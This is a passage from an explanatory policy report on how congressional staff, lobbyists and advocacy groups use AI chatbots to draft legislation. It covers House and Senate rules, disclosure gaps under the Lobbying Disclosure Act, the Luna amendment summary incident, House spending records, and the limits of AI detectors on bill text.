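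### Whether staff may enter an unpublished bill

The 2023 guidance told offices not to give chatbots drafts of legislation. Whether that is still the rule is surprisingly hard to establish.

There is a good case that House staff are still barred from entering draft bills into AI tools. Sensitive material remains off limits, the 2023 guidance classed draft legislation as sensitive, and nothing public shows that the House has changed that classification. The POPVOX Foundation, whose staff have reviewed the internal policies, still lists unpublished bills in its model policy among the material aides should not enter.

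The original ban was introduced because a consumer chatbot might leak the text. The House has since bought Copilot, which officials considered a more secure way to keep congressional work inside a single system. A Republican aide told the Post about using Copilot to write appropriations amendments, which are normally unpublished at that stage. The House has also ordered its officers to advance AI tools for drafting, which would be of little use if nobody could enter a draft into them.

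Whether staff may use an AI tool on an unpublished bill probably depends on the product. Copilot under a House license is the most likely to be allowed, a chatbot on an aide's personal account is the least likely, and an office's own ChatGPT or Claude subscription is somewhere in between. No public House document makes these distinctions, so an aide who wants certainty has to check HouseNet or ask.

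### Approved tools and Copilot licenses

The House had approved four chatbots by June 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation listed them in an interview with Tews (2026), *Can Congress Use AI?*. Wilson also told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the requirements for approval (*ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*).

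A staffer who wants to use something else can submit a request form. The Chief Administrative Officer's staff then conduct a cybersecurity review and discuss the proposed use with their AI Center of Excellence, which coordinates the officer's work on AI. They send a recommendation to the committee.

In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, submitted to House appropriators in March 2026, Wilson wrote that product reviews of more than a year were "not uncommon" and that some requests received no formal response. Every product goes through the same process, however low its risk. Wilson was asking for money to speed up reviews and so had a reason to emphasize the delays. But the committee noted in its own 2024 reports that the Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding.

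Slow reviews give staff a reason to use products the House hasn't approved. Luna told the Post that many staff use Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is not one of the four Wilson named.

In spring 2024 the Chief Administrative Officer was gathering feedback on paid ChatGPT accounts from several of the House's institutional offices. The Committee on House Administration listed the Legislative Counsel, the House's drafting office, as one of them. Charlotte Lee said in August 2026 that the office's attorneys can't use commercially available AI, but she may have been describing their ordinary work or a restriction introduced after the feedback was gathered.

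House staff got Copilot later than ChatGPT. In March 2024 the Chief Administrative Officer announced the removal of the commercial version from House computers, pending a version designed for government. The House bought 6,000 licenses in the summer of 2025, offices could sign up from January 2026, and Microsoft began training staff in February. By August the House had extended the deal.

Copilot is unusual in that it is designed to refuse political requests, such as criticizing a party or a politician. An aide could still use it to draft an amendment that moves money from one line of a spending bill to another, but might turn to Claude or ChatGPT if Copilot refused to draft a bill that opens with findings about an administration's failures.

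An office is also supposed to have its own AI policy before it can get Copilot. The Post reported that this was the requirement "in theory", which suggests some doubt about whether anyone checks. The House has not published what the policy must contain, so an office might qualify with one that doesn't mention disclosure. The Post mentioned the condition only for Copilot, and offices can buy other chatbots themselves. The civic technology company POPVOX analyzed House spending records from early 2025 to early 2026 and found offices paying for both ChatGPT and Claude.

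All these approvals are for chatbots, which a person has to keep instructing. Neither chamber had formally approved AI agents for internal use by May 2026, according to Wilson in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff. Agents can carry out a series of steps without a person involved in each one. An aide may discuss a bill with Claude, but has no formal approval to let an agent research the subject, write the text and email it to the drafting office. Lobbyists and advocacy groups are under no such limit, and Wilson wrote that they were already using agents in their dealings with Congress.

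The Senate has been clearer about unpublished material. In 2023 it allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with nonsensitive data, but in March 2026 it approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official Senate data. It has not approved Claude. The approval memo, reproduced in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists "drafting and editing documents" among Copilot's uses and offers each employee a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. It does not require disclosure of AI use, but it makes the tools subject to the Senate's AI policy, which is not public, and to the policies of individual offices.

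### What individual offices require

Each member decides how much AI their office will use. Wilson told Tews that some offices had fully adopted it and others had banned it. Two aides on the same committee could therefore work under opposite rules. The drafting office receives text from both and cannot know which rules applied unless someone tells it.

The POPVOX Foundation offers a model policy, the *Generative AI Use Policy*, that offices can adapt. It forbids staff to let AI replace human judgment on policy positions or on the final editing of public material, or to enter "draft legislation not yet public" into AI tools. Staff must check facts and citations and are responsible for whatever they produce and sign off on. The recommended uses include research, newsletters, talking points and meeting agendas, but not bill drafting.

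The ban on entering unpublished bills fits poorly with how people use chatbots. An aide could ask for a bill from a one-sentence idea without entering any draft legislation. Once the aide edited the answer, however, it would be an unpublished draft, and pasting it back in for corrections would seem to break the policy. A careful aide would have to check the draft without the chatbot, which may be a good thing, but the aide could still pass the unchecked first answer to someone else without violating this provision.

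The model policy requires staff to report suspected misuse of AI, but an aide who follows the rules when using an approved chatbot to write a bill doesn't have to report it. The policy also doesn't require staff to label the text as AI-generated, and it directs them to edit the text to match the office's voice.

*Unleashing Efficiency*, an earlier paper from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, came closer to recommending internal disclosure than the model policy does. It encouraged offices to experiment as long as they were "transparent about AI's use" and managers could monitor it. An office could apply this advice by requiring aides to tell the legislative director whenever a chatbot produces the first version of a bill, but the model policy doesn't include such a rule.

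Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products", such as floor speeches or public remarks. Staff must take AI training and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also carries out unannounced spot checks.

The examples of final products don't include bills, and a first draft for the Senate's own drafting lawyers arguably isn't final. A rule that relies on staff to disclose AI use works badly if they are embarrassed about it, but spot checks can find the use anyway. Inspectors who look only at finished documents have the same difficulty as any other reader in telling whether AI was used, while those who ask to see the chatbot conversation may learn how the text began. The published account of the checks doesn't include details of what inspectors examine.

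At the other end of the range, a former senior staffer called one House office "a free-for-all" and wasn't sure what the House's rules were or whether the team had followed them. Staff in an office like that could still tell the drafting attorneys about their use of AI, but nothing in the office's practice would prompt them to.

### Where a duty to disclose might come from

None of the known House-wide rules clearly requires an aide to tell anyone that a chatbot wrote a bill. The strength of that conclusion varies, because some of the texts are public and others are not:

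| Rule or guidance | Is the text public? | Duty of internal disclosure | Duty of public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 notice and guidance | In part, through quotations | Users in the ChatGPT Plus program had to report to the Chief Administrative Officer until February 2024 | None known |
| 2024 guardrails | Yes | None, only "considerations" | None, only "considerations" |
| HITPOL 8 | No | Possibly a manager's approval before use | None reported |
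| H.Res. 5 order | Yes | None | None |
| Office policies | Mostly no | Varies by office | None known |

The manager's approval under HITPOL 8 is the most likely source of a current duty to disclose. If bill drafting counts as a more sophisticated use, an aide has to ask before having Claude write a bill, so a supervisor will know about it. But a manager can approve a type of work without being told which texts it produced. If a chief of staff tells everyone in January that they may use Claude for first drafts, nobody has to mention it again, and by June the chief of staff might not know which bills started that way. The approval also stays within the member's office, so the drafting attorneys would not learn of it.

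The best evidence against an unpublished House rule requiring labels on AI-written materials is the Post's conclusion about Luna's summary. The Post's reporters, who had obtained internal House policies, wrote that using AI to write legislative materials did not violate House rules. Luna's office had not deliberately labeled the summary as AI-written, and if the policies had required a label, the reporters would presumably have called its absence a violation. This evidence is indirect, but it agrees with POPVOX's account, which mentions approval by a manager but no label.

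### Penalties and enforcement

A House staffer who breaks the AI rules could lose access to the tools, be suspended or fired, or face a fine or prison, according to the Post. An internal policy can't create a crime by itself, so a staffer could presumably be imprisoned only for conduct that also broke a criminal law.

Nobody the Post asked could name a staffer whom either chamber had formally disciplined for breaking its AI rules. People familiar with House operations knew of no enforcement action by the Chief Administrative Officer, whose spokesperson would not comment on possible cases. Offices can deal with their own employees informally, so some discipline may not have become public. The Republican press secretary who caught an assistant using AI against office policy described a "very robust conversation".

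Detection depends mostly on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. Such reporting would be difficult even if everyone knew the rules, and most of the staffers the Post interviewed said they did not. Staff also told Wilson in every training session that they were unsure what the House permits. An aide who doesn't know whether the House forbids entering an unpublished bill into Claude can't report a colleague for doing it.

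An aide who uses an approved chatbot to write a bill without disclosing it does not appear to risk any of these penalties, unless the office has a stricter policy or the aide needed a manager's approval and did not get it. Disclosure could be riskier than silence for an aide who used Grok or pasted the member's unpublished draft into a personal account, because telling a supervisor could reveal a violation that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

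## What lobbyists and advocacy groups must disclose

The House's AI rules apply to people who work for the House, so a trade association or campaign group can use any chatbot to write a bill before sending the text to a member's office. The main federal disclosure law for such groups, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires paid lobbyists to register and file reports, but it does not require them to say who or what wrote the text they give to Congress.

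### What registered lobbyists report

Congress wanted the act to show the public the "identity and extent" of paid lobbyists' efforts, according to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2018). Emailing a draft bill to an aide on behalf of a client is one of those efforts, because the act defines a "lobbying contact" to include written messages to members and their employees about federal legislation, "including legislative proposals". Preparing for a contact counts as lobbying activity, so the time a lobbyist spends having Claude write the draft counts too.

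A lobbyist's employer has 45 days to register. The registration lists the client, the issues and the individual lobbyists, along with any senior government or congressional jobs the lobbyists held in the previous 20 years and any convictions for crimes such as bribery or fraud. It also lists outside organizations that pay more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and help direct it. The employer then reports quarterly on the specific issues and bills, the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

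Neither list includes who wrote a proposed text. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, 2025) doesn't add this, and *Notices and Announcements* (Clerk of the House, 2026) shows no new requirement on authorship or AI through July 2026. The Clerk and the Secretary have no power to write substantive regulations under the act, so a duty to disclose AI use would presumably need new legislation.

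The guidance is stricter about subject matter. A bill number alone is not enough, because readers should be able to tell from the report which issue the client cares about. A report might list "H.R. 1234, tax credit for family caregivers" and state that the lobbyists contacted the House, but it would not name the member's office or include the draft. A lobbyist who wrote the whole bill could file the same description as one who only phoned an aide to support it.

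Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist who emails a draft bill to a House office has to identify the client only if the client is foreign, and must also name certain other foreign entities with a stake in the outcome. In a conversation, an official can ask who the client is and whether the lobbyist is registered, and the lobbyist has to answer. The act doesn't require the lobbyist to say who wrote the draft, even if the official asks. It also has no special record-keeping rules, so it doesn't require the lobbyist to save the chatbot conversation.

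### Who does not have to register

Many people who send text to Congress never file a report. The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. The employer must also pass a money threshold, which last changed in January 2025.

| Who sends the draft | Why the act may not require registration |
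|---|---|
| A volunteer | The work is unpaid |
| An employee who contacts Congress once | A lobbyist makes more than one contact |
| An employee who lobbies for 15% of the job | The share of time is below 20% |
| A group using its own staff | Its lobbying costs are no more than $16,000 a quarter |
| A lobbying firm | The client pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying |
| A church | Its own communications are exempt, though a firm it hires may have to register |

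The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count material that a group makes available to the public as a lobbying contact. It also does not cover grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact Congress. A group could have ChatGPT write a model bill, post it online and ask supporters to send it to their representatives, and none of this would require it to register.

Another exemption covers written answers to an official's request for "specific information". If an aide asks a trade association for bill language, the association might argue that its reply qualifies, but it is unclear whether a complete draft counts as information. Under the guidance, exempt messages can still be lobbying activities if they support other contacts.

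A group can also fall outside the act because of how it divides the work. The guidance gives the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while another spends 25% but contacts nobody. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns. The second lawyer could spend that time drafting bills with Claude for the first to send to officials.

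Chatbots could move more groups below the 20% threshold. Suppose a charity's only policy employee works 480 hours in a quarter, and the charity's lobbying costs exceed $16,000 whether or not it uses AI. Without a chatbot, the employee spends 60 hours writing a bill and 50 hours dealing with aides, which is 110 hours, or 23% of their time. If ChatGPT cuts the writing to 5 hours, the total falls to 55 hours, or 11%. The charity would no longer have to register, even though it sent the same bill to the same offices.

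### The Citigroup bill

Outside groups were writing bills long before chatbots, and the public usually found out only when someone obtained the original draft. In October 2013 the House passed H.R. 992, which would have let federally insured banks keep more types of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as crop prices or interest rates). The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, required banks to move some derivatives into separate affiliates without federal deposit insurance.

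The New York Times reported in May that more than 70 of the 85 lines in the House committee's bill reflected language from Citigroup's lobbyists, according to Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013). That is over 80% of the bill, although a line can reflect the lobbyists' language without copying it. The closest match was in two crucial paragraphs, which Citigroup prepared with other Wall Street banks and the bill repeated nearly word for word, according to Democracy Now!'s summary of the story, *Citigroup Lobbyists Help Write House Bill to Deregulate Trading* (2013).

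Reporters could count the matching lines because The Times and Mother Jones had obtained Citigroup's draft, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) noted. A lobbying report would have shown at most that Citigroup lobbied the House on the bill and roughly what it spent on lobbying that quarter. Even the comparison could show only that the words came from Citigroup. If Citigroup had used a chatbot to write them, reporters would have found the same 70 lines and had no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

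### Model bills in the states

Interest groups also write model legislation, text meant for lawmakers in many places to copy. In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of the practice. The two newspapers used software to compare known model bills with nearly 1 million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found at least 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of these became law.

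The 10,000 bills are only about 1% of those searched, but the true number is certainly higher. The software looked for identical text, so it missed bills that reworded a model bill's ideas. It also missed bills copied from model bills it didn't have for comparison.

Sponsors often couldn't identify the source either. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and 20 of them either didn't know where the bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Five insisted the bill was their own work, even though several passages were nearly verbatim copies. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was surprised to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, only one of them as the main sponsor. Pennsylvania legislators recruit cosponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author.

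Most of the copying took place in state legislatures, but model bills reach Congress too. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, promoted "Right to Try" bills, which give terminally ill patients access to experimental drugs. Forty-one states passed them, and Congress enacted a version in 2018.

The investigation quoted a 2017 email in which the Wisconsin Assembly speaker's office asked the legislature's nonpartisan drafters to have an attached Goldwater model bill on campus speech "drafted as stated". Wisconsin opens its drafting files to the public, but the Center for Public Integrity reported separately that more than half of the states keep theirs confidential. Attorney-client confidentiality would cover an equivalent email to the House's drafting office, so a reporter could get it only if the member's office or the outside group released it.

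### What chatbots change

Citigroup could afford lawyers who understood the rule it wanted to change. A three-person charity usually can't afford such lawyers, but it can now use ChatGPT to draft a bill that looks finished. This gives small groups some of the access that banks have long had, but a charity where no one knows tax law can't tell whether the bill amends the right part of the tax code.

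Chatbots also make it easy to disguise a model bill. Copying used to be the easiest way to supply the same bill to 20 lawmakers, and text-matching software detects copying. A group can now ask a chatbot for 20 differently worded versions. One might read, "A hospital shall not charge a family caregiver for parking during a patient's stay." Another might read, "Relatives who care for an admitted patient may park at the hospital free of charge." The policy is nearly the same, but a search for identical phrases would find almost nothing.

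Rewording a bill to hide its source can change the law in ways the group didn't intend. The second version, for example, may exclude a friend who looks after the patient. Bills that amend existing law are also harder to disguise, because every version has to name the same section and strike the same words. A search for bills that amend that section would find the different versions, although it wouldn't prove that they shared an author. Many groups also want credit for their model bills and have little reason to hide them. Chatbots could plausibly be used to reword bills in bulk to avoid detection, but this isn't a documented practice in Congress.

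In March 2023, two Harvard-based technologists, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, warned that lobbyists could use AI to write "microlegislation", small changes to large must-pass bills that would be worth a lot to a client but hard for lawmakers to notice (The Washington Times, 2023). The annual defense bill, with its hundreds of amendments, would be an obvious target. This was a forecast, and lobbyists could already write such changes by hand. AI would mainly help them find places where a few words are valuable and produce many attempts.

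### From an advocate's chatbot to the drafting office

Suppose an advocate at a small caregivers' charity asks Claude for a bill creating a $1,000 tax credit. Information about the draft's origin can disappear at each stage on its way to becoming a bill:

1. **The advocate copies Claude's answer into a document.** The conversation stays in the advocate's account. Unless the advocate copies a stray line along with the bill, the document has no label showing that Claude wrote it.
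2. **A colleague edits the draft and adds the charity's name.** Anyone who opens the file now sees a charity's proposal. If the charity shares it with a coalition, other groups may pass it on without knowing about Claude.
3. **The advocate emails the draft to a member's aide.** The aide knows which group sent it, but the lobbying act doesn't require the email to mention Claude.
4. **The aide sends it to the drafting office.** If the aide forwards the charity's email, the attorney can see which group supplied the text. If the aide pastes the text into a new message, the charity's name may disappear too.
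5. **The attorney rewrites or formats the text.** Rewriting removes some of Claude's wording, and confidentiality covers anything the attorney has learned about the source.
6. **The member introduces the bill.** Neither the bill's heading nor a "by request" label would identify the charity or Claude.

Emailing the draft to the aide is probably the most important stage, because it is the last time someone who knows Claude was used handles it. The aide could ask whether a chatbot wrote the draft, and the advocate could say yes without breaking any confidence. If neither brings it up, nobody in the House may find out that a chatbot was used.

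A lobbying report would come too late to help the drafting attorney. If the charity is registered and sends the draft on 5 January, its report for that quarter is due on 20 April. The report would give the bill's subject and its number, if it has one by then. If the charity falls below the thresholds, it would file no report.

### Text that bypasses the lawyers

In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House of Representatives. Policy staff had told Priestley they were worried that lobbyists might use AI to write proposals and amendments and take them directly to a legislative committee. "LLMs enable people to think they have a lawyer in their pocket," Priestley said, referring to large language models. She warned that if a committee chair accepted the text and it skipped legislative counsel, it could pass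 without legal review.

Priestley herself uses chatbots to do research and suggest changes to draft bills, then has another person check the work. Vermont legislators have no personal staff, so they may depend more on text written by outsiders than members of Congress do.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was less worried. He told McQue that senior staffers, and eventually the members, vet early drafts. That vetting should catch a bill with an obviously wrong policy, but a staffer without legal training could easily miss a citation to the wrong subsection.

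The risk is probably smaller in the US House, where nearly all bills go through the drafting office, but the office's "formatting only" track skips legal review. Burke told appropriators that the track was partly meant to help the Clerk and the Government Publishing Office process text that the drafting office had not prepared. Some text is evidently prepared elsewhere, but Burke didn't say how much of it came from lobbyists.

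Priestley knew of no specific case in which a lobbyist's AI-drafted text had bypassed legislative counsel. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Politico learned about bad AI drafts from people familiar with the office that has to repair them, and lawyers in such an office wouldn't see a draft that was never sent to them.

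## How undisclosed AI use can be detected

Neither House rules nor lobbying law clearly requires anyone to label AI-drafted text, so outsiders have to look for traces of it. The known traces are chatbot output pasted by mistake, payments to AI companies recorded in the House's accounts, and results from AI detectors, which are programs that estimate from a text's wording alone whether AI wrote it. Pasted output can prove that AI contributed to one document. Spending records and detectors cover much more of the House's work, but neither has proved that a chatbot drafted a specific bill.

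### The stray line in Luna's summary

In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. The amendment would require the Secretary of Defense to designate the military's support work at the southwest land border as a "named operation" and give it a separate line in the budget request. The House Rules Committee bases its public summaries of amendments on information from their sponsors, so a summary can appear online even if no drafting attorney has seen it.

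The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Luna's summary opened with the words "increasing example specific factors", followed by a reference to another bill and then "11:25 AM????Claude responded:". The description of the amendment came next.

The summary's opening words have nothing to do with the border. The reference to another bill reads "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)", and the round number looks like an example from a set of instructions. Many other sponsors' summaries use the same wording for real bills. Most likely, the aide showed Claude how a summary should read, then accidentally copied the end of that request along with the answer.

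Washington Post reporter John Hudson shared a screenshot on 24 June with a caption implying that Claude had written the amendment itself, according to The Advocate (2026). The screenshot showed only the summary, so it didn't support that claim.

Someone soon removed the stray words. The House Rules Committee's page for the defense bill, *H.R. 8800* (2026), lists the amendment as number 1239 with a clean summary. The entry still reads "Version 1" and lacks the "Revised" label that many other amendments carry. The page therefore shows no sign of Claude or of the correction. The evidence survives in screenshots, news stories and *Incident 1641* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures.

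Claude may still have written the corrected official summary. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* quoted 23 full words that followed the marker, and the corrected summary begins with exactly those words. Whoever corrected it apparently deleted only the stray words. The same summary then appeared in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the amendments due for debate.

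The House adopted Luna's amendment by voice vote, in a package with dozens of others. The rules the House approved on 21 July allowed 40 minutes of debate on such a package. Members probably had little time to read past the summaries.

### Luna's explanations

Luna's account of what Claude had done changed. According to Gizmodo, she deleted a post that seemed to confirm that AI had at least edited a bill, and replaced it with one saying that AI had been used only on a summary. The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* quoted a post in which Luna said AI had been used to check the summary's spelling and grammar, "not the actual amendment text itself".

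In another post Luna called the text in the screenshot "an AI summary of the bill that's also used for spellcheck", which suggests that Claude wrote the summary and didn't just proofread it. She later told the Post there was "nothing illegal about him [the staffer] doing a summary". The pasted fragment seems to include instructions on format, which fits writing a little better than proofreading. But a chatbot also returns a complete text when it corrects a draft, so only the full conversation could show which of the two Claude did.

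Luna also made a broader claim, that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI." She argued that all House bill text comes from the drafting office and that its attorneys may not use AI. Even if they never use it, a bill could still contain AI-written text, because the attorneys work from text that aides and outside groups send them. The Republican aide who told the Post about writing appropriations amendments with Copilot is a counterexample to Luna's claim.

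### Did Claude write the amendment too?

No public evidence shows that anyone used generative AI to draft the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The text contains no chatbot marker. Its cross-references work, but an attorney would probably have fixed any that didn't. Every page is stamped 3:57 p.m. on 22 June and has a file path that appears to belong to the drafting office. That would be normal, because Foxx (2026) had told members in *Announcement for H.R. 8800* that the office should provide the text of their amendments.

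The file's name ends in digits that read as 23 June 2026, 11:26:10 a.m. Other amendment files on the committee's site have similar endings, which fit the filing deadline of 5 p.m. on 18 June. Amendments with times before the deadline have no "late" label, while several with later times do. If the digits record the upload, Luna's office submitted the amendment about a minute after the 11:25 a.m. time in the pasted line.

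On that reading, the aide already had the finished amendment, asked Claude for a summary while filling in the form, and submitted the answer almost at once. This supports Luna on the main point, because the answer in the screenshot came the morning after the time stamped on the amendment's text and so can't have been its source. The quick submission also suggests that nobody spent long checking the summary.

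The timing doesn't rule out that someone in Luna's office or an outside group had Claude write a first version of the amendment days earlier and sent it to the drafting office. The posted text would look the same. Luna acknowledged the use of AI for the summary, but its use for the amendment is only a possibility.

The case is also weak evidence of how often aides use chatbots for summaries. Members filed more than 1,300 amendments to the bill, and this is the one that became known for a stray chatbot line. Chatbots generally offer a button that copies only the answer, and an aide who used it would leave no such line, however much of the summary Claude had written.

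### House spending on AI tools

House offices have to account for what they spend, and the House publishes the payments every quarter. CNBC searched these records for AI companies and found at least $113,740 in payments over the 12 months to 31 March 2026, as Quartz reported. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* covered one more quarter and a wider range of products:

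| | CNBC | POPVOX |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| ChatGPT | $100,580 in 798 payments | $112,442 in 916 payments |
| Claude | $13,160 in 37 payments | $13,396 in 38 payments |
| Other AI tools | None counted | $30,855 |
| Total | $113,740 | $156,693 |

The two counts agree well, and the extra quarter can account for the small differences in the ChatGPT and Claude figures. Most of POPVOX's "other" spending went to two tools not obviously suited to writing bills: Otter.ai, which transcribes recordings, and Descript, which edits audio and video.

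Offices paid $70,985 for AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier and 45% of the total for all five quarters. Some of that may be for annual subscriptions that offices pay for in January, a pattern POPVOX warned about with larger software vendors, but seasonal timing alone shouldn't explain the increase over the same months of 2025.

The amounts are still small for an institution the size of the House. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when the House approved it in 2023. At that price, $100,580 would pay for about 420 accounts for a year. By comparison, roughly 3,000 of the House's Copilot licenses were in use by August 2026.

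Neither count includes Copilot. POPVOX found nearly $2.2 million in payments to Microsoft under the Chief Administrative Officer, but the entries have descriptions such as "maintenance / repairs", and none mentions Copilot. The records also leave out free accounts and any subscription an aide pays for personally. One Republican aide told the Post about loading years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account.

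House spending records could miss a lot of AI use. Luna said that a lot of staff use Grok, but POPVOX found only one House payment to its maker, xAI, in 15 months, for $300. Either Luna exaggerated or most of that use costs the House nothing.

Searching by product name can also produce false matches. When POPVOX searched for Google's chatbot Gemini, it found a $63.75 payment to a food vendor called Gemini Happy Ice, which it excluded.

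Senate spending reports are even harder to search than the House's because they don't identify software vendors in the same way, according to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?*. POPVOX found no payments to AI companies in the Senate data it had processed, but cautioned that this didn't mean senators' offices weren't using AI. House accounts also don't include spending by lobbyists and advocacy groups.

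Even a complete list of payments would not show what the tools were used for. Representative Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota said her staff used ChatGPT to organize bills and constituents' material into a searchable database, then to produce briefing memos from it. That subscription would look the same in the accounts as one an aide used to write bills.

CNBC found that Democratic members' offices spent $54,165 on AI tools and Republican offices $15,782, with ChatGPT purchases in 44 Democratic and 27 Republican offices. Democrats may use AI more, or Republicans may rely more on Copilot and free accounts, but neither would show which party has more AI-drafted bills. Spending records are most useful for checking a denial, since an office that says it has no access to ChatGPT would have trouble explaining a monthly payment for it.

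### Running Congress through a detector

Congress does not run AI detection on its own documents. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker, an outsider, ran the entire Congressional Record and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram provided much of the detection for free.

The Congressional Record is the official account of proceedings in both chambers. Besides floor speeches, it contains "extensions of remarks", a section where members can publish material they never delivered aloud, such as tributes and congratulations. Pangram classified about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of extensions of remarks as largely AI-written. When Decker also counted lighter AI use, the figure for speeches almost doubled. The extensions of remarks were mostly classified as either entirely AI-written or entirely human-written.

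These results are believable for extensions of remarks. A tribute to a retiring fire chief, for example, is ordinary prose that no attorney rewrites and hardly anyone reads closely. If the 26% figure is roughly right, many offices are already publishing AI text under a member's name. Those offices may be more careful with bills, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to bills.

Decker found that the AI-written speeches were wordier, used "we" more than "I", and referred less often to particular bills or to anything specific. Chatbots may write vague speeches, or Pangram may be more likely to flag a vague speech, whoever wrote it. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because Pangram's results determine which speeches count as AI-written.

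Decker examined whether AI use had changed the bills that members propose. He had Claude rate each text on five scales, including economic and social policy, for about $30 in total. The ratings correlated well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure of how liberal or conservative members are. Within both parties, AI text was more socially progressive than other text. The difference was smaller in bills, where it seemed to come from resolutions rather than substantive legislation. Decker attributed the difference mainly to the chatbots' writing style and to the kinds of text that offices give to AI. He found no change in the policies that members proposed, and members who used AI didn't produce more bills after he accounted for their earlier productivity.

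Decker concluded that there was so far no need to worry about AI degrading the quality of Congress, but that goes further than the results. The drafting office's concerns are definitions, citations and half-formed policies, and a bill can reflect its sponsor's intended ideology while citing the wrong subsection. Also, if the detector, Pangram, classified some AI-drafted bills as human and some human-drafted bills as AI, the two groups would look more alike than they are. A commenter from the POPVOX Foundation objected that counting bills misses any effect on their quality, on oversight and on help for constituents.

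Decker has withdrawn one of his findings, that staffers who changed jobs took their AI use to the new office. AI use was rising across Congress, so an office's use would often go up after a new aide arrived, whatever the aide did. Decker had meant to remove that general trend but found that the calculation hadn't done so. After the correction, there was no evidence that staffers bring their AI use with them. The article's introduction still presents the original result.

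### How many flags would be wrong

A false positive is a text written by a person that a detector labels as AI-written. Even a low rate of false positives can make a search for something rare unreliable. Suppose that 3% of the 10,564 bills introduced in the 118th Congress were AI-drafted and that a detector catches 80% of those. Nobody has measured either rate for bills, and the 3% matches Decker's figure for floor speeches only by coincidence.

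On these assumptions there are 317 AI-drafted bills, of which the detector flags 254 and misses 63. People drafted the other 10,247. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of those, 102 of its 356 flags are false positives, or 29%. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, 10 of its 264 flags are false positives, or about 4%.

| Assumed share of bills that are AI-drafted | Assumed false-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
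|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 254 | 102 | 29% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 254 | 10 | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 85 | 105 | 55% |

The detector is equally good in the first and last rows, but more than half of its flags in the last row are wrong, only because there are fewer AI-drafted bills to find.

A researcher measuring how common AI-drafted bills are can estimate the number of false positives and subtract it from the number of flagged bills. A reporter who wants to name a member can't make this correction, because a flag doesn't show whether that particular bill is a false positive. The member could respond by releasing the bill's drafting history, but would have to give up the confidentiality of the office's work.

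Decker says Pangram makes a point of having no false positives, and cites a 2025 evaluation by Jabarian and Imas for the company's "exceptional accuracy". One reader replied that no detector could be entirely free of them. Even a perfect score on ordinary prose wouldn't establish the false positive rate for bills, which are a very unusual kind of writing.

### Why bills are a hard case

Amber Hulse, the South Dakota state senator, told the Post that "your ears will start to pick up" a speech that AI wrote. Detectors similarly rely on differences between the words that people and language models tend to choose. Bills leave little room for such differences. Luna's amendment begins "Not later than 180 days after the date of the enactment", a phrase that aides, attorneys and chatbots all use because it is the standard way to set a deadline. The next few lines are mostly the names of officials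 and a list of purposes in the usual format.

It is hard to predict which way an AI detector would err on legislative text. It might treat the predictable wording as a sign of AI and flag bills that attorneys wrote by hand. Or it might associate statutory language with human authors and miss a bill that Claude wrote in full. A one-line appropriations amendment also has almost no wording to analyze. A detector would probably do best on a bill's "findings", the opening statements about why the law is necessary, because they are closer to normal prose.

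Redrafting by the House's attorneys weakens detection further. If a chatbot drafts a bill and chooses a tax deduction, and an attorney keeps the deduction but rewrites every sentence, a detector's "human-written" label would be correct for the wording but wouldn't show that the most important choice came from the chatbot. If an aide instead works out the policy, writes the bill and has Claude tidy the sentences, a detector may flag the bill even though it is only AI-assisted.

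Bills on the drafting office's "formatting only" track should keep more of a chatbot's wording, so a detector should be more likely to identify AI use in them, but the office doesn't publish which bills those are. Text matching exposed thousands of state bills copied from model legislation, but it requires the source text, which in this case is a chatbot's answer stored in a private account.

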